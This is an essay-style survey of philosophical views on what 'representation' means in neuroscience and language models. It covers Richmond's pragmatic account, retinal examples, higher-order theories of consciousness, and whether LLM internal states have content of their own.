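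Unlike Heemskerk, Egan doesn't think content has to be justified as part of the theory, because she treats it as a gloss. Richmond describes a dilemma that critics pose for her. If being a representation is a trivial status, Egan's view is hard to distinguish from the view that brains have no representations. If it is substantial, we should be able to define it in the usual way and include the special features Egan mentions in the definition.

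Richmond's own proposal is to ask what the concept of representation does for science instead of what a representation is. Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. They could record every voltage, but it would be easier to treat the voltages as 1s and 0s and the circuits as logical operations. They could then use what they know about logic to model the physical device.

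Richmond thinks neuroscientists do something similar. A mouse that has wandered in search of food can often return home by an efficient path. We can calculate that path from the distances and directions the mouse has travelled. If we treat neural states as representing those distances and directions, our calculation becomes a hypothesis about how the mouse's brain works. In this sense, the environment serves as a model of the brain.

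This would fail as a definition, because one person's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's, but neither represents the other. Richmond avoids the problem by not offering a definition. He points out that ecologists can explain a fall in the number of fish by a loss of trees, even though biologists can't define "fish" or "tree". He also rejects the suggestion that this makes representations unreal, because the neural states exist and have effects, and claims about them can be true.

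Richmond treats error in the same way. If someone mistakes a perfect replica for a face, Richmond would ask whether the case reveals anything about how people recognise faces, not whether the person's brain has really misrepresented the replica. Calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern researchers mainly want to explain, and they can then decide whether to include it in their model.

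This account describes some scientific disputes well. In research on the motor cortex, one side models neurons as tuned to features of the body and the environment, such as the direction of a movement. The other side models the whole area as a system whose activity unfolds by its own dynamics. They disagree about which model works better, and a definition of representation wouldn't help either side.

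It is less clear why borrowing structure from the environment works for some systems and not others. Richmond says it is most likely to work for complex systems that evolution or design has adapted to those structures. Someone who wants a definition could reply that this is already the beginning of one. Sprevak and Fallon report a related argument by Eric Hochstein, who distinguishes showing that representations are useful in science from showing how natural ingredients make them up. Hochstein thinks neither project can succeed without the other. If so, the second can't be set aside in the way Richmond wants.

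Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that neuroscientists can't make the concept of representation precise yet, because they don't know what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like. It might refer to single neurons, to whole networks or to processes that unfold over time. A definition adopted now could exclude the states that turn out to matter.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa use the retina to illustrate the purpose of the concept of representation. If you press on your closed eye, you may see flashes of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. But scientists say these neurons represent light, because only the response to light has a recognised role in vision. The concept connects neural activity to a cognitive ability. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think scientists should keep it as long as they use it for that purpose, but don't defend vagueness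 that only serves someone's career.

One reader objected that if scientists don't know what a successful explanation would look like, they may not recognise one when they find it. This is too strong, since scientists can often tell that an explanation is better than its predecessor without first specifying the ideal one. The reader also doubted that any number of correlations could show what a neural state means. This objection applies to any theory that tries to derive content from natural facts, however precise its definitions.

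Ambiguity is easier to defend in a whole field than in a single paper. A field can leave the general concept open while each researcher states what a particular result supports, for instance that a linear decoder can read a face's identity from activity in a brain area, but that nobody has tested whether the brain uses that information. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of precision to computer scientists. They also think that once we accept many notions of representation, it matters much less which one is the real one. Ramsey's demand is reasonable for anyone who claims that a state explains behaviour because it is a representation, but an engineer who compares two layers of a network makes no such claim.

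### Consciousness, belief and understanding

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some research, such as the study of consciousness, needs more from the concept of representation than the three levels provide. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person also has a suitable representation of that state. But a representation can meet the conditions of all three levels without being conscious. In blindsight, for example, visual information can guide behaviour even though the person reports seeing nothing. A representational theory of consciousness therefore has to add another condition.

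Patrick Butlin asks whether large language models have higher-order representations, meaning representations of their own internal states. These might explain how models can describe, predict and explain their own behaviour. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Butlin finds some initial evidence that models have them but doesn't consider it conclusive. To show that the models are conscious, someone would also have to establish that a higher-order theory of consciousness is correct and that the models' representations are of the kind it requires.

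A system could have states that carry useful information and affect its behaviour without believing or understanding anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act before attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a language model. Most philosophers think that a true belief must also be justified or have the right kind of origin to count as knowledge.

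"Represent" can also refer to an ability rather than a state that explains the ability. If we say that someone can represent the meaning of "unicorn", we may just mean that they understand the word. We would still have to explain how they understand it, perhaps by describing states in their brain. This is one reason many researchers can say that language models have representations of language and also deny that the models understand it.

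Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the internal states of language models are about anything beyond text. Stevan Harnad asked an earlier version of this question about older AI systems, whose symbols seemed to have meaning only because people interpreted them. Williams (2025) notes that much AI research, including work with probes, assumes that models have representations.

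Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state has content of its own if it carries information about something in the world and if a selection process favoured it because carrying that information helped the system. The second condition comes from theories that base content on function.

Language models can meet the first condition because people write about the world, so text carries information about it. The models' link to the world is indirect, but so is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities. Fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate, is the best case for the second condition. If this training preserves a state because the state carries information that leads to true answers, the state has been selected for carrying that information.

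Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that encode the positions on the board, and these states affect their predictions. Cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images may learn only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't by itself give the model's states new content. Training can give them new content when it connects perception, action and success, as it does in some recent models for controlling robots.

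One reader objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to produce successful behaviour. If a model's states have content for this reason, a controller's states would seem to have it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this for some controllers, because they say that a system can have content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The example still shows that their conclusion implies little about a system's intelligence.

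They also suggest that the content of a model's states may not match human concepts. A model learns from human writing, but success in its training is unlike anything in human life, so it may divide the world into different categories. Researchers who train probes on human labels could easily miss such content, because a probe trained to detect dogs only measures how well some pattern in the model matches our category of dogs.
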